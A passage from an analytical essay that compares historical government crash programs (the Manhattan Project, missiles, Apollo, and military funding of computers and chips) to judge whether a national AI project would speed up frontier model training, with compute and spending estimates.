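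The Soviet Union turned its small wartime program into a crash program after Hiroshima. Some 600,000 people worked on it, by one estimate that Wellerstein cites. Soviet spies, including the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb, and Soviet designers copied it for their first test on August 29, 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Historians commonly credit espionage with saving the Soviets a year or two. Knowing that a bomb was possible also helped. But they still had to find uranium and build a reactor to turn it into plutonium, which took most of the roughly four years that America had a monopoly on the bomb.

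### Missiles and the Moon

The US Air Force had studied an intercontinental missile on and off since 1946, with little money. By early 1954 hydrogen bombs were becoming light enough for a rocket to carry, and a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised that a missile could be ready in about six years if the government made an exceptional effort. The Air Force put Bernard Schriever in charge of the project that summer, and in September 1955 President Eisenhower made the missile a top national priority. Spending on long-range missiles of all kinds rose from about $14 million in fiscal 1954 to more than $1 billion in fiscal 1957, over 0.2 percent of US output.

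Under a method Schriever called "concurrency", his contractors developed the Atlas missile while others built the factories and launch sites and the Air Force trained crews. He also had a different company develop a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper co-written by Lenfle, which argues that the bomb and the first ballistic missiles both violated the textbook rule of finishing one phase before starting the next. The first Atlas launch failed in June 1957, but the missile flew its full range in November 1958 and entered service in September 1959.

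This haste also had drawbacks. Crews had to load Atlas with liquid oxygen shortly before launch, which made it slow to fire and vulnerable to attack. The Air Force retired it in 1965, along with the first version of Titan. Their replacement, Minuteman, was a solid-fuel missile that could wait in a silo for years and launch in about a minute. The Air Force approved Minuteman in 1958, flew it with all three stages in February 1961 and put the first ones on alert in October 1962. The program also became an important early buyer of computer chips.

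President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The program cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and the Saturn V rockets made up a third of it. In 1966, the peak year, Apollo accounted for $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. Some comparisons put Apollo's peak share of the economy at twice the Manhattan Project's, but they count all of NASA's spending.

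Apollo relied less on parallel routes. NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon, chose one in 1962 and built only that. It saved time in testing instead. Engineers had usually flight-tested a new rocket one stage at a time, but the first Saturn V launch, in November 1967, had all three stages live.

### How much time they saved

The estimates below are rough. They compare each program with a slower schedule or with what other countries managed.

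| Program | Full effort begins | Goal reached | Time saved | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | September 1942 | July 1945 | At least one to three years | Soviet and British bomb programs |
| Atlas | Mid-1954 | September 1959 | Several years | Earlier Air Force plans, which ran well into the 1960s |
| Minuteman | 1958 | October 1962 | About six years | First comparable Soviet missile |
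| Apollo | May 1961 | July 1969 | Decades | No other country has landed anyone |

The Manhattan Project took just under three years. At the Soviet pace of four years, it would have finished about a year later, and at the British pace, about three years later. Both countries knew a bomb would work and had learned a lot from the American project, so the time saved was probably greater than these comparisons suggest. Lenfle thinks that without the urgency, managers would have done more basic research first and the bomb would have come years later.

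Apollo's figure is the largest because no other country has thought a crewed Moon landing worth the price. The figure is better evidence of how much the United States was willing to spend than of how fast the program moved.

### Aircraft

The record for aircraft is more mixed. The jet engine began without a crash program. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, patented a design in 1930, but the Air Ministry showed little interest, and a private German company, Heinkel, flew the first jet plane in August 1939. The war then sped up development. British and German jet fighters both entered service in 1944, and the German Me 262 was about 100 miles per hour faster than the best Allied propeller fighters.

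The B-29 bomber was closer to a crash program. The Army ordered hundreds before the prototype first flew in September 1942, and it paid for a rival bomber, the B-32, in case the B-29 failed. The B-29 reached combat in June 1944. Production alone cost about $2.5 billion, more than the entire Manhattan Project, according to a rough tally in the comments under Wellerstein's article on costs. The B-29 flew farther and higher than its predecessors, but it was an advanced version of a familiar kind of aircraft.

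Progress in aircraft speed later stalled. The official record was 469 miles per hour in 1939 and 2,070 in 1965. The SR-71, an American spy plane, raised it to 2,193 in 1976, and no crewed jet has officially beaten that since. Despite its enormous budget, the F-35, the main new American fighter of recent decades, is slower than some fighters of the late 1950s.

Part of the explanation is physical. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so, other things equal:

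engine power needed ∝ speed³

Doubling an aircraft's speed takes about eight times the power, and at around three times the speed of sound the heat from air friction weakens ordinary aluminum. The military also found less use for speed once satellites could take reconnaissance photographs and missiles could catch fast planes, so it spent its money on stealth, sensors and electronics instead. Military funding helped engineers exploit a new kind of engine very quickly, but it could not keep speed rising once that engine neared its practical limits.

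### The conditions for a crash program

The United States also tried to speed up energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. It spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than it spent on either the bomb or Apollo, but observers generally consider the results weaker. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference to the bomb and Apollo programs having a threat, a single clear goal and a government that would use the result itself. Gross and Sampat agree with earlier critics that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for climate research, which has many kinds of users, most of them private.

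Crash programs also work best when scientists already understand the basic principles. The Army took over the fission work from OSRD only after scientists had achieved a chain reaction. During the war, OSRD also tried both to increase penicillin production from a known mold and to synthesize the molecule, whose structure nobody knew. By June 1945 firms were making nearly 650 billion units a month from mold. Chemists had promised a synthetic version within months, but the program shut down without one.

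AI seems to meet this condition if the goal is a much larger model, but less clearly if the goal is reliable control of systems smarter than people, which Aschenbrenner also wants from a project. Supporters of a national project can point out that developers already know how to make a more capable model, by using more training compute. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, therefore treat such a project mainly as a matter of buying chips and power. But they also warn that large increases in scale require trial runs that take time, and note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more work to train than expected. No theory predicts exactly what a model of a given size will be able to do.

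The bomb and the Moon landing each had an unmistakable test of success. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI made artificial general intelligence the goal, but no single test can show that a system has reached it. Hyperdimensional's comparison of AI to electricity implies that there is no end point at all. A government could choose a narrower, clearer goal, such as automating AI research, and measure how much of that research the systems complete without help, though success would still be a matter of degree.

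AI clearly doesn't meet the condition of little earlier funding. The Manhattan Project's annual spending grew 58-fold between 1942 and 1944, and missile spending grew even more between 1954 and 1957. By contrast, Berg and Ho projected in mid-2025 that American AI hardware would cost about $230 billion a year over the next few years without such a program. A program with the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would raise that by only about half, even if all the new money went to hardware. Supporters can reply that private developers neglect some things, such as protecting their models from spies, and that pooling their chips could matter more than new money. That would be an argument for consolidation, which could work without a Manhattan-sized budget.

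The government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, and it cared little about cost. Most AI revenue comes from businesses and consumers, who care about price and can switch to a competitor. A national project could ignore these customers and build models only for defense and intelligence agencies. But much of the case for AI's importance rests on its use throughout the economy, which requires models that are cheap to run.

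Urgency depends on the perceived threat, and observers disagree about whether the United States is in a race with China. The German case suggests that even a threat that isn't real can speed up a program if officials believe in it.

The radar program may be a closer match for AI than the bomb. According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD did not need many competing routes for radar, because the science was more advanced and Britain had already supplied the key component. It concentrated the work at MIT, in a laboratory that grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. The laboratory improved one radar set after another, sent staff to the front to see how soldiers used them, and worked with manufacturers' engineers throughout. Frontier developers also improve their models step by step, with constant feedback from users. But they are already large and well funded, so a government that copied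 the radar program would mostly duplicate their work.

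## What did military money do for computers and chips?

Military money built much of the American computer industry in the 1940s and 1950s, and government orders brought the integrated circuit into mass production in the 1960s. In the 1980s the Pentagon spent nearly a billion dollars on advanced chips and another billion on artificial intelligence, with much weaker results. The main difference was the size of the private market. The government bought nearly all of the first chips, but by the 1980s it bought less than a tenth of the world's output.

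### The first computers

In 1943 the US Army needed artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them. It paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a room-sized machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, the electronic switches of the time. The team finished it in late 1945, after the war had ended, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. In Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026), the Harvard historian Matthew Hersch says the digital electronic computer would not exist without American government support. That probably goes too far, because British codebreakers had an electronic computing machine, Colossus, by early 1944, though the British government paid for it.

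For the next 15 years the US government supplied about three-quarters of the money in computing, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The sums were small at first, about $15 million to $20 million a year in 1950, and nobody coordinated them. The Navy, the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Bureau of Standards all ordered or built their own machines, and critics complained of waste. Private firms still depended heavily on the money. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research in the 1950s and about 35 percent as late as 1963. IBM built the 701, an early computer, partly because it had assurances that the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one.

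The largest project was SAGE, an air defense system that collected radar reports and showed operators where enemy bombers were. It grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that MIT had started for the Navy in 1944 as part of a flight simulator. Whirlwind had to respond to a pilot's actions as they happened, which no computer could yet do. Its designer, Jay Forrester, first estimated its cost at $875,000, but by 1947 he was asking for almost $3 million. The Navy was planning to cut Whirlwind's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 when the Air Force, alarmed by the Soviet atomic bomb, took over most of the funding.

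Forrester's team also needed faster, more reliable memory, so it developed magnetic core memory, which stores each bit of data in a tiny magnetized ring. Within five years of its debut in Whirlwind, core memory had replaced every other kind of computer memory, and it stayed dominant until 1973.

SAGE was a doubtful military investment. It cost $8 billion to $12 billion, and by the time the last of its 23 centers opened in 1963, the Soviet Union could attack with missiles that SAGE was not designed to stop. But its commercial effects were large. IBM built 56 computers for it, earned over $500 million and at the peak had 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the project. IBM then used what it had learned to build SABRE, the airline reservation system that it sold from 1964.

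The people who worked on SAGE spread the knowledge further. By 1963, the nonprofit company that wrote its software had trained more than 10,000 employees, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. The company saw itself partly as a university for programmers and deliberately let them leave rather than raise salaries to match outside offers.

*History of Computing #1*, from Dr. Dobb's, suggests that without SAGE, IBM might have lacked the money or knowledge to develop System/360, the 1964 family of computers that dominated business computing. Nobody can test that, but IBM lists System/360 among the products that grew out of SAGE. Apollo's contractors, by contrast, passed on few measurable benefits to their neighbors. SAGE's technology may have spread more widely because airlines and other businesses also needed computers that could handle information as it arrived.

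According to the National Research Council, the computer industry became independent of government money in the early 1960s, when System/360 and SABRE were creating a large business market.

### The chip the services did not plan

Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 to improve telephone switching, and transistors gradually replaced vacuum tubes. By the late 1950s engineers could build circuits with thousands of transistors, but they had to wire the separate parts together, and many failures happened at the connections. The armed services badly wanted smaller and more reliable electronics for missiles and aircraft, and each one paid for its own solution. Slomovic describes them in a study for the RAND Corporation, Slomovic (1988), *Anteing Up*:

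- The Navy's Project Tinkertoy spent about $5 million from 1950 to 1953 on automating the assembly of small circuits. It worked, but new ways of producing transistors had made it obsolete by the time it ended.
- The Army's Micromodule program spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963, mainly at the electronics company RCA, on packing standard parts into small modules.
- An Army laboratory and the Navy each worked on "thin-film" circuits, which engineers make by laying down thin layers of material on a base.
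- The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", which aimed at solid devices that would do the work of a whole circuit without containing recognizable transistors or other parts.

None of these became the integrated circuit, which puts all the parts of a circuit on a single piece of semiconductor. On August 28, 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, working without government funding, demonstrated a circuit made entirely of semiconductor parts. On September 12 he demonstrated the first integrated circuit, with all its parts on a single bar of the semiconductor germanium. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture integrated circuits in quantity and applied for a patent in July 1959. Almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defense-sponsored projects, according to a 1977 MIT report that Slomovic quotes.

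The services' programs may still have helped. Slomovic writes that Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in mind when Kilby did his work, and that the variety of research programs made it obvious that a large customer was waiting. The Air Force also quickly gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop the new circuits, though it kept its molecular electronics program going.

### Buying down the price

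Private firms were skeptical about integrated circuits, which at first cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use them in System/360. The government took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for Apollo would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, an improved version of its solid-fuel missile.

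The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Slomovic, who took them from the economist John Tilton. The last column is the total minus government purchases.

| Year | All integrated circuits | Bought by US government | Government share | Bought by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
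| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government's share of purchases fell because other buyers, who had bought almost nothing in 1963, were spending more than the government by 1967. The government never cut its own purchases in these years.

Tilton estimated that the average price of an integrated circuit fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968. Early government orders contributed to this because chips become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. A factory makes hundreds of identical circuits on a thin disk of silicon, called a wafer, and throws away the ones that do not work. Slomovic reproduces typical success rates from the 1970s:

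share of good chips = wafers that survive processing × circuits that pass the first test × chips that survive assembly × chips that pass the final test

The overall yield was about 9 percent for a new product (0.70 × 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.75) and about 26 percent for a mature one (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90). A manufacturer that had learned to make a chip well therefore got nearly three times as many good chips from the same wafer.

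Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, each doubling cut the price per bit by 32 percent. Dividing Tilton's sales figures by his prices gives about 80,000 integrated circuits sold in 1962 and 134 million in 1968, which implies that the price fell by a little under a quarter with each doubling.

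A small early order can lower the price of chips as much as an enormous later one, because the price falls with each doubling of total output. A manufacturer that has made 100,000 chips needs to make only another 100,000 to double its total, but after 100 million it needs to make another 100 million. Apollo used about 200,000 chips through 1965 at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, for a total of only $4 million to $6 million. Minuteman II overtook Apollo as the largest buyer in 1965.

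Government agencies also helped firms by paying while the work was under way, which eased cash flow, and by giving detailed reports on how the chips performed. They paid higher prices than private buyers did. In the late 1950s, the military paid about twice as much per semiconductor device. Agencies usually wanted a second company to be able to make each part, so manufacturing knowledge passed from one firm to another.

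History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* credits the government's volume orders with steeply lowering costs and settling doubts about reliability. The fall in costs as production grew cannot prove that the orders caused it, because manufacturing methods were also improving for other reasons. Private demand was also emerging. The start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped a computer with integrated circuits in 1964, while IBM did not ship one until 1969. Without Apollo and Minuteman, chips would probably still have become cheap, but some years later.

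### The Pentagon becomes a small customer

The government's share of the market for all semiconductors, including single transistors, fell from a peak of 48 percent in 1960 to 6 percent in 1973. Its purchases fell only from $258 million to $201 million, while the whole market grew from $542 million to nearly $3.5 billion. Its share recovered to 12 percent by 1977, but by then chipmakers were designing mainly for computers, calculators and cars.

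Military customers were also unattractive to chipmakers. They wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, demanded special testing and expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for the decades that a weapon stayed in service. By the late 1970s, the chips in newly deployed weapons were at least ten years behind those on the commercial market, and the gap was growing.

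The Pentagon responded in 1980 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program, or VHSIC. Its first phase aimed for chips with features 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) wide, and its second aimed for 0.5 microns. The program had cost about $918 million when it ended in 1990, according to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). This made it the government's largest semiconductor research effort of the decade.

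The program soon fell behind schedule. Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that by December 1984 the six contractors had produced only about half of the 29 planned types of chip, most of them in small numbers. Only one contractor had demonstrated its chips in a working subsystem by the deadline, and three expected to be about 18 months late. Fewer than 2 percent of the chips that came off the production lines worked, and each usable one cost about $5,000. The program's estimated cost had risen from $339 million to $781 million, mainly because the Pentagon had added subsidies for manufacturing the chips and putting them in weapons.

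GAO (1985) questioned whether the subsidies were needed. The Pentagon itself predicted that the price would fall from $5,000 to $1,500 by 1987 without them and to $500 with them. On those figures, more than three-quarters of the reduction would have happened without the subsidies. GAO recommended withholding another $62 million for putting the chips into weapons. The Pentagon disagreed, and Congress increased the program's funding.

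Weapons builders were slow to adopt the chips. By 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was getting new circuit cards that used them. Slomovic attributes this partly to the government, which had risked using untested chips in Apollo and Minuteman but later came to fear cost overruns and bad publicity. Some leading firms did not take part. Intel refused, and its 1989 commercial processor, the 80486, had more than a million transistors.

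VHSIC did draw in private money. Its contractors invested about $300 million of their own, and GAO found more than a dozen other companies spending their own money to keep up with them. The program also produced VHDL, a language for describing circuits that engineers still use to design chips. The program office, judging its own work, claimed that VHSIC had maintained American leadership in chips. Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, concludes that the program brought no major technical advances and that its main success was pushing American chipmakers toward longer-term research.

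In December 1986 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called military buying "a relatively insignificant factor" for the semiconductor industry. The Pentagon accounted for less than 10 percent of the world market by value and about 3 percent by number of chips. Yet its weapons depended on the industry's health, and the industry was losing ground to Japan. American firms that sold memory chips to other companies had fallen from nearly all of the world market to less than 5 percent in little more than a decade. Military orders could no longer keep the industry at the frontier, so the board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) proposed that the Pentagon spend about $200 million a year on a manufacturing consortium that would also help commercial firms.

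### An earlier mobilization for AI

The Pentagon had meanwhile started a national effort in artificial intelligence, the Strategic Computing Initiative. It ran from 1983 to 1993 under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and cost just over $1 billion. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) tells the initiative's history. DARPA commissioned the book but stopped funding it before it was finished, and Roland and Shiman came to their own, fairly critical conclusions.

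The goal was "machine intelligence", computers that could see, hear, speak and reason. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer designs and AI software were ready for large advances and that the agency could develop them together. Congress was worried about Japan, which had announced a "Fifth Generation" computer program aimed at AI, and President Reagan was increasing military research. To help win support for the plan, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, built it around three military products: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

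Kahn and Cooper never fully agreed on how the program should work. Kahn wanted to fund promising research and see what it made possible, while Cooper wanted the three products to set the research agenda and deadlines. Both had left by the end of 1985.

The results were uneven:

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Navy battle management | Worked. By 1987 one program did in 90 minutes what took the Pacific Fleet's staff about 15 hours. |
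| Speech recognition and understanding written language | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983. |
| Computers with many processors working at once | Worked, but proved very hard to program. |
| Self-driving vehicle | Passed tests of obstacle avoidance in 1987, but DARPA canceled it. |
| Pilot's assistant | Produced some useful components before DARPA canceled it. |
| General-purpose expert system | Failed. |

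The failure of expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers collect from human specialists, did the most damage. DARPA had hoped for a single system that developers could adapt to any task, but each successful program needed its own custom design. Computer vision also fell short, because no method could reliably turn millions of data points into a coherent picture of a road. Secrecy also hindered the work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who were building an advisory program for an aircraft carrier had no security clearances, so the Navy removed the classified information before sending the program back for improvement. The researchers had to guess what had been removed and test their work with made-up data.

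One of the program's planning tools reportedly saved enough money organizing transport for the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without testing it.

Budget cuts were part of the trouble. DARPA had planned to spend $150 million a year from 1986, but had only about $104 million that year and $102 million the next. Congress had cut military research and passed a law requiring automatic reductions in the deficit. Reagan protected his missile defense program, so other research absorbed more of the cuts. The vehicle and battle management projects did not get the parallel computers they expected.

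Roland and Shiman emphasize management more. The plan required chips, computers, software and vehicles to arrive in the right order and work together, but DARPA's managers changed often and tried at least eight different ways of coordinating them. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, doubted that anyone could direct such a complicated technology from Washington. The agency turned to its work on fast computers for scientific problems, which was going better, and quietly closed the initiative on June 30, 1993.

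*ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of the book, offers another explanation, that many of the goals were premature. Later events support this. Today's leading models are neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules, and they needed far more computing power than DARPA could buy in the 1980s. The initiative did come close to this approach. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, taught the university's self-driving van to steer with a small neural network, but most of the initiative's AI money went to other approaches.

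The initiative's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether more money would speed up AI now, when developers have a method that improves with scale. It is better evidence that the government can choose the wrong method. The Army, Navy and Air Force backed the wrong designs for small electronics in the 1950s, and DARPA made a similar mistake with expert systems. The government could correct the first mistake in the 1960s by buying Kilby's integrated circuit, but no company had a working alternative to expert systems to sell in the 1980s.

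### The Soviet choice

The Soviet case shows that a dominant buyer is not enough to ensure fast progress, because the government was the only important customer for computers throughout this period. Soviet engineers built capable machines of their own. The BESM-6, which entered production in the late 1960s, could perform about a million operations a second, and scientists used it for many years. But Soviet institutes designed many incompatible computers, so users had little software to share.

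Around 1970 the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 and, with its Eastern European allies, built a family of machines called the Unified System. Copying gave Soviet users access to a huge body of existing software. But the first copies appeared only in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Some leading designers had objected to the plan because it would take people and factories away from original work.

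Copying had worked well for the Soviet atomic bomb because one working design was enough. Computers kept improving, so a country that copied each generation would always be behind. Historians disagree about how much copying contributed to the Soviet lag, since Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives. The American government bought from competing firms and could abandon its own designs when a firm came up with something better.

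### Where AI stands

On the evidence from computers and chips, public money has the largest effect when the government is the main customer. The government's share of purchases is an imperfect guide, because new technologies have few buyers and the government may just be the first. But the same kind of military buyer achieved less with VHSIC than with Minuteman, despite having far more money.

Frontier AI looks much more like the chip market of the 1980s than that of 1962. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $200 million in one year, that would equal only about 0.4 percent of the company's annualized revenue in May 2026. Classified contracts could raise the true share, but they would have to be very large to change this comparison.

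The size of the gap is easy to calculate. If other customers pay a developer $47 billion a year, then:

government spending needed = $47 billion × share ÷ (1 − share)

| To match the government's share of | Share | Needed per year, at one developer |
|---|---|---|
| All semiconductors, 1973 | 6% | $3 billion |
| Integrated circuits, 1968 | 37% | $28 billion |
| All semiconductors, 1960 | 48% | $43 billion |
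| Integrated circuits, 1963 | 94% | about $740 billion |

The last figure is more than two-thirds of the $1.07 trillion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The government could afford the smaller amounts, but they would have less effect than Apollo's few million dollars did, because businesses and consumers have already placed the early orders that gave developers a reason to expand.

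The government is still the main customer for some uses of AI. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Most of this would pay for drones, not frontier models. Military drones have few other buyers, so large guaranteed orders could lower their cost, much as Minuteman lowered the cost of chips. To speed up progress on frontier models, a government would probably have to do something that ordinary customers cannot, such as combining several developers' chips for a single training run.

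## Would a national project train much larger models sooner?

By the end of 2027, a national project that pooled American developers' chips could probably train a model about ten times larger than any single developer would. Most of that gain would come from chips that private companies were buying anyway, and little from new government money. It is less clear how much a larger model would help, because recent progress has come more from better training methods than from bigger training runs.

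### The estimate, line by line

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, imagined the US government starting a project that pools private developers' chips and costs as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the space program did at its peak. They assumed plenty of money and political support, and asked how large a training run physical limits would allow.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train. The largest run that Berg and Ho knew of in mid-2025 was xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

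Their first calculation starts from money:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly spending at NASA's peak share of GDP (0.8 percent) | $244 billion |
| Part of it that buys hardware | 80 percent |
| Three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30 percent more computing every year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years' worth at first-year prices |
| Speed of Nvidia's H100 chip per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second |
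| Gain from calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 times |
| Share of the theoretical speed that a real run achieves | 40 percent |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |

Multiplying these together gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho call this about 10,000 times GPT-4, but 5,700 times is closer.

Their second calculation leaves out government money. It extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumes that one project gets nearly all the AI chips in the United States, equivalent to 27 million H100s. These could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. This figure seems to rest on slightly more generous assumptions than the first. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so applying the same 40 percent and doubling gives 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, very close to the article's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027.

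The headline figure is 500 times the training compute of Grok 3. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, which would have taken the frontier from Grok 3 to roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. The project would therefore be about ten times ahead of the trend, or 1.7 years at that growth rate, which Berg and Ho round to two.

### Pooling chips and adding money

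The same conversion works for each part of the gain:

years gained = ln(how many times larger the run is) ÷ ln(4)

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling chips would give the largest developer four to five times as much computing, even if the project put the same fraction of its chips into its biggest run as developers do now. The rest of the tenfold gain would come from putting a larger fraction of the chips into one run. The table adds the possible effect of new government money, assuming that private hardware spending averages the $230 billion a year Berg and Ho projected and that 80 percent of the new money buys hardware.

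| Source of the gain | Size of the run multiplied by | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling American developers' chips | 4 to 5 | 12 to 14 months |
| Putting a larger share of them into one run | about 2 | about 6 months |
| Adding $122 billion a year (the Manhattan Project's share of GDP) | about 1.4 | about 3 months |
| Adding $244 billion a year (NASA's share of GDP) | about 1.85 | about 5 months |

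The last two rows are optimistic because they assume chipmakers could supply the extra chips at the same price. Berg and Ho concede that a large government order could push prices up, which is the problem Goolsbee found with scientists' wages.

Developers also use their chips to answer customers' questions and test new ideas, and pooling would stop nearly all of that work for 100 days. A government could not keep this up for long without cutting off the businesses that pay for the chips. Pooling would also increase the project's computing only once. After the merger, that computing would grow no faster than the country's supply of chips, so pooling would bring larger models forward by about a year without speeding up the growth that follows.

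### Power, Taiwan and trial runs

Berg and Ho estimate that their 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 5.7 gigawatts that New York City uses on average, but they do not expect this to delay the project. Since 2021, power companies had added 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity to their plans for 2027, and 7.4 gigawatts of it would cost about $8 billion.

The 7.4-gigawatt estimate may be too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts, or 38 with cooling and other overheads. Berg and Ho halve this because newer chips use less energy for the same work, then take 40 percent because the chips would run at 40 percent utilization. But a chip that achieves 40 percent of its theoretical speed can still draw most of its rated power. Without that last step, the estimate is about 18 gigawatts, twice the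 new gas capacity. Splitting the run between several sites would make the power easier to find, and Berg and Ho treat a single site as the worst case.

They also suggest adding power from plants near two large data center sites, in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania. Raising each site to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2 percent of generating capacity in Texas and 6 percent in Pennsylvania. They say the government could requisition this power under the Defense Production Act, but the Act has not allowed that since 1953. Priority orders could still put the project first in line for turbines and other equipment, which might be nearly as useful.

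A government is most likely to start such a project in a crisis, and the most obvious crisis is a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips. The war would create political support for the project but also cut off its supply of new chips. The stock of chips already in the United States would then matter more than any budget, which is a reason to pool existing chips rather than try to buy new ones.

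Money would not shorten the trial runs that Berg and Ho also worry about. The 2027 date depends on three years of chip purchases starting in 2025, and as of December 2026 the government has not begun any. It could still pool chips that companies have bought in the meantime.

### Private spending overtook the estimate

In mid-2025, NASA's peak share of GDP looked like an ambitious budget for AI. Private firms now spend far more.

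Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four firms expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon's $220 billion alone is close to what NASA's budget would be today at its peak share of the economy. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds Oracle and SpaceX and finds that the six companies are investing at a rate of $1 trillion a year.

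These totals overstate spending on AI in the United States, since the companies also build abroad and Amazon also buys warehouses. Klein's figures for the whole US economy avoid this problem, but they include ordinary office computers:

| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak year | 0.8% |
| Business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings, 2009–2024 average | 1.3% |
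| The same, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |

The increase since the earlier period, 1.2 percent of GDP, is one and a half times NASA's peak share. If the government now added $244 billion a year to the $1 trillion, the total would rise by about a quarter, equal to about two months of growth at the old rate of fourfold a year.

Extra money might not buy even that, because physical supply seems to be the tighter limit. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion after outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity, according to Fitzgerald. In its stock market filing, quoted by Klein, Anthropic gives "constraints on available compute" as one reason for developing its own data centers.

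So private firms have done much of what Berg and Ho wanted a national project to pay for, but without merging. The pool of chips that a government could consolidate is probably growing at least as fast as they expected. That doesn't mean anyone would want to use it for one enormous training run.

### Smaller runs and better methods

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more out of the same computing. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 3, the largest models would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of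 2026, some 50 times the upper bound for these Claude models.

Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute, thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. He expects the company's next, larger model to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷, a quarter of his earlier forecast (comments under backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Other developers keep their figures secret. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their figures may be higher (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

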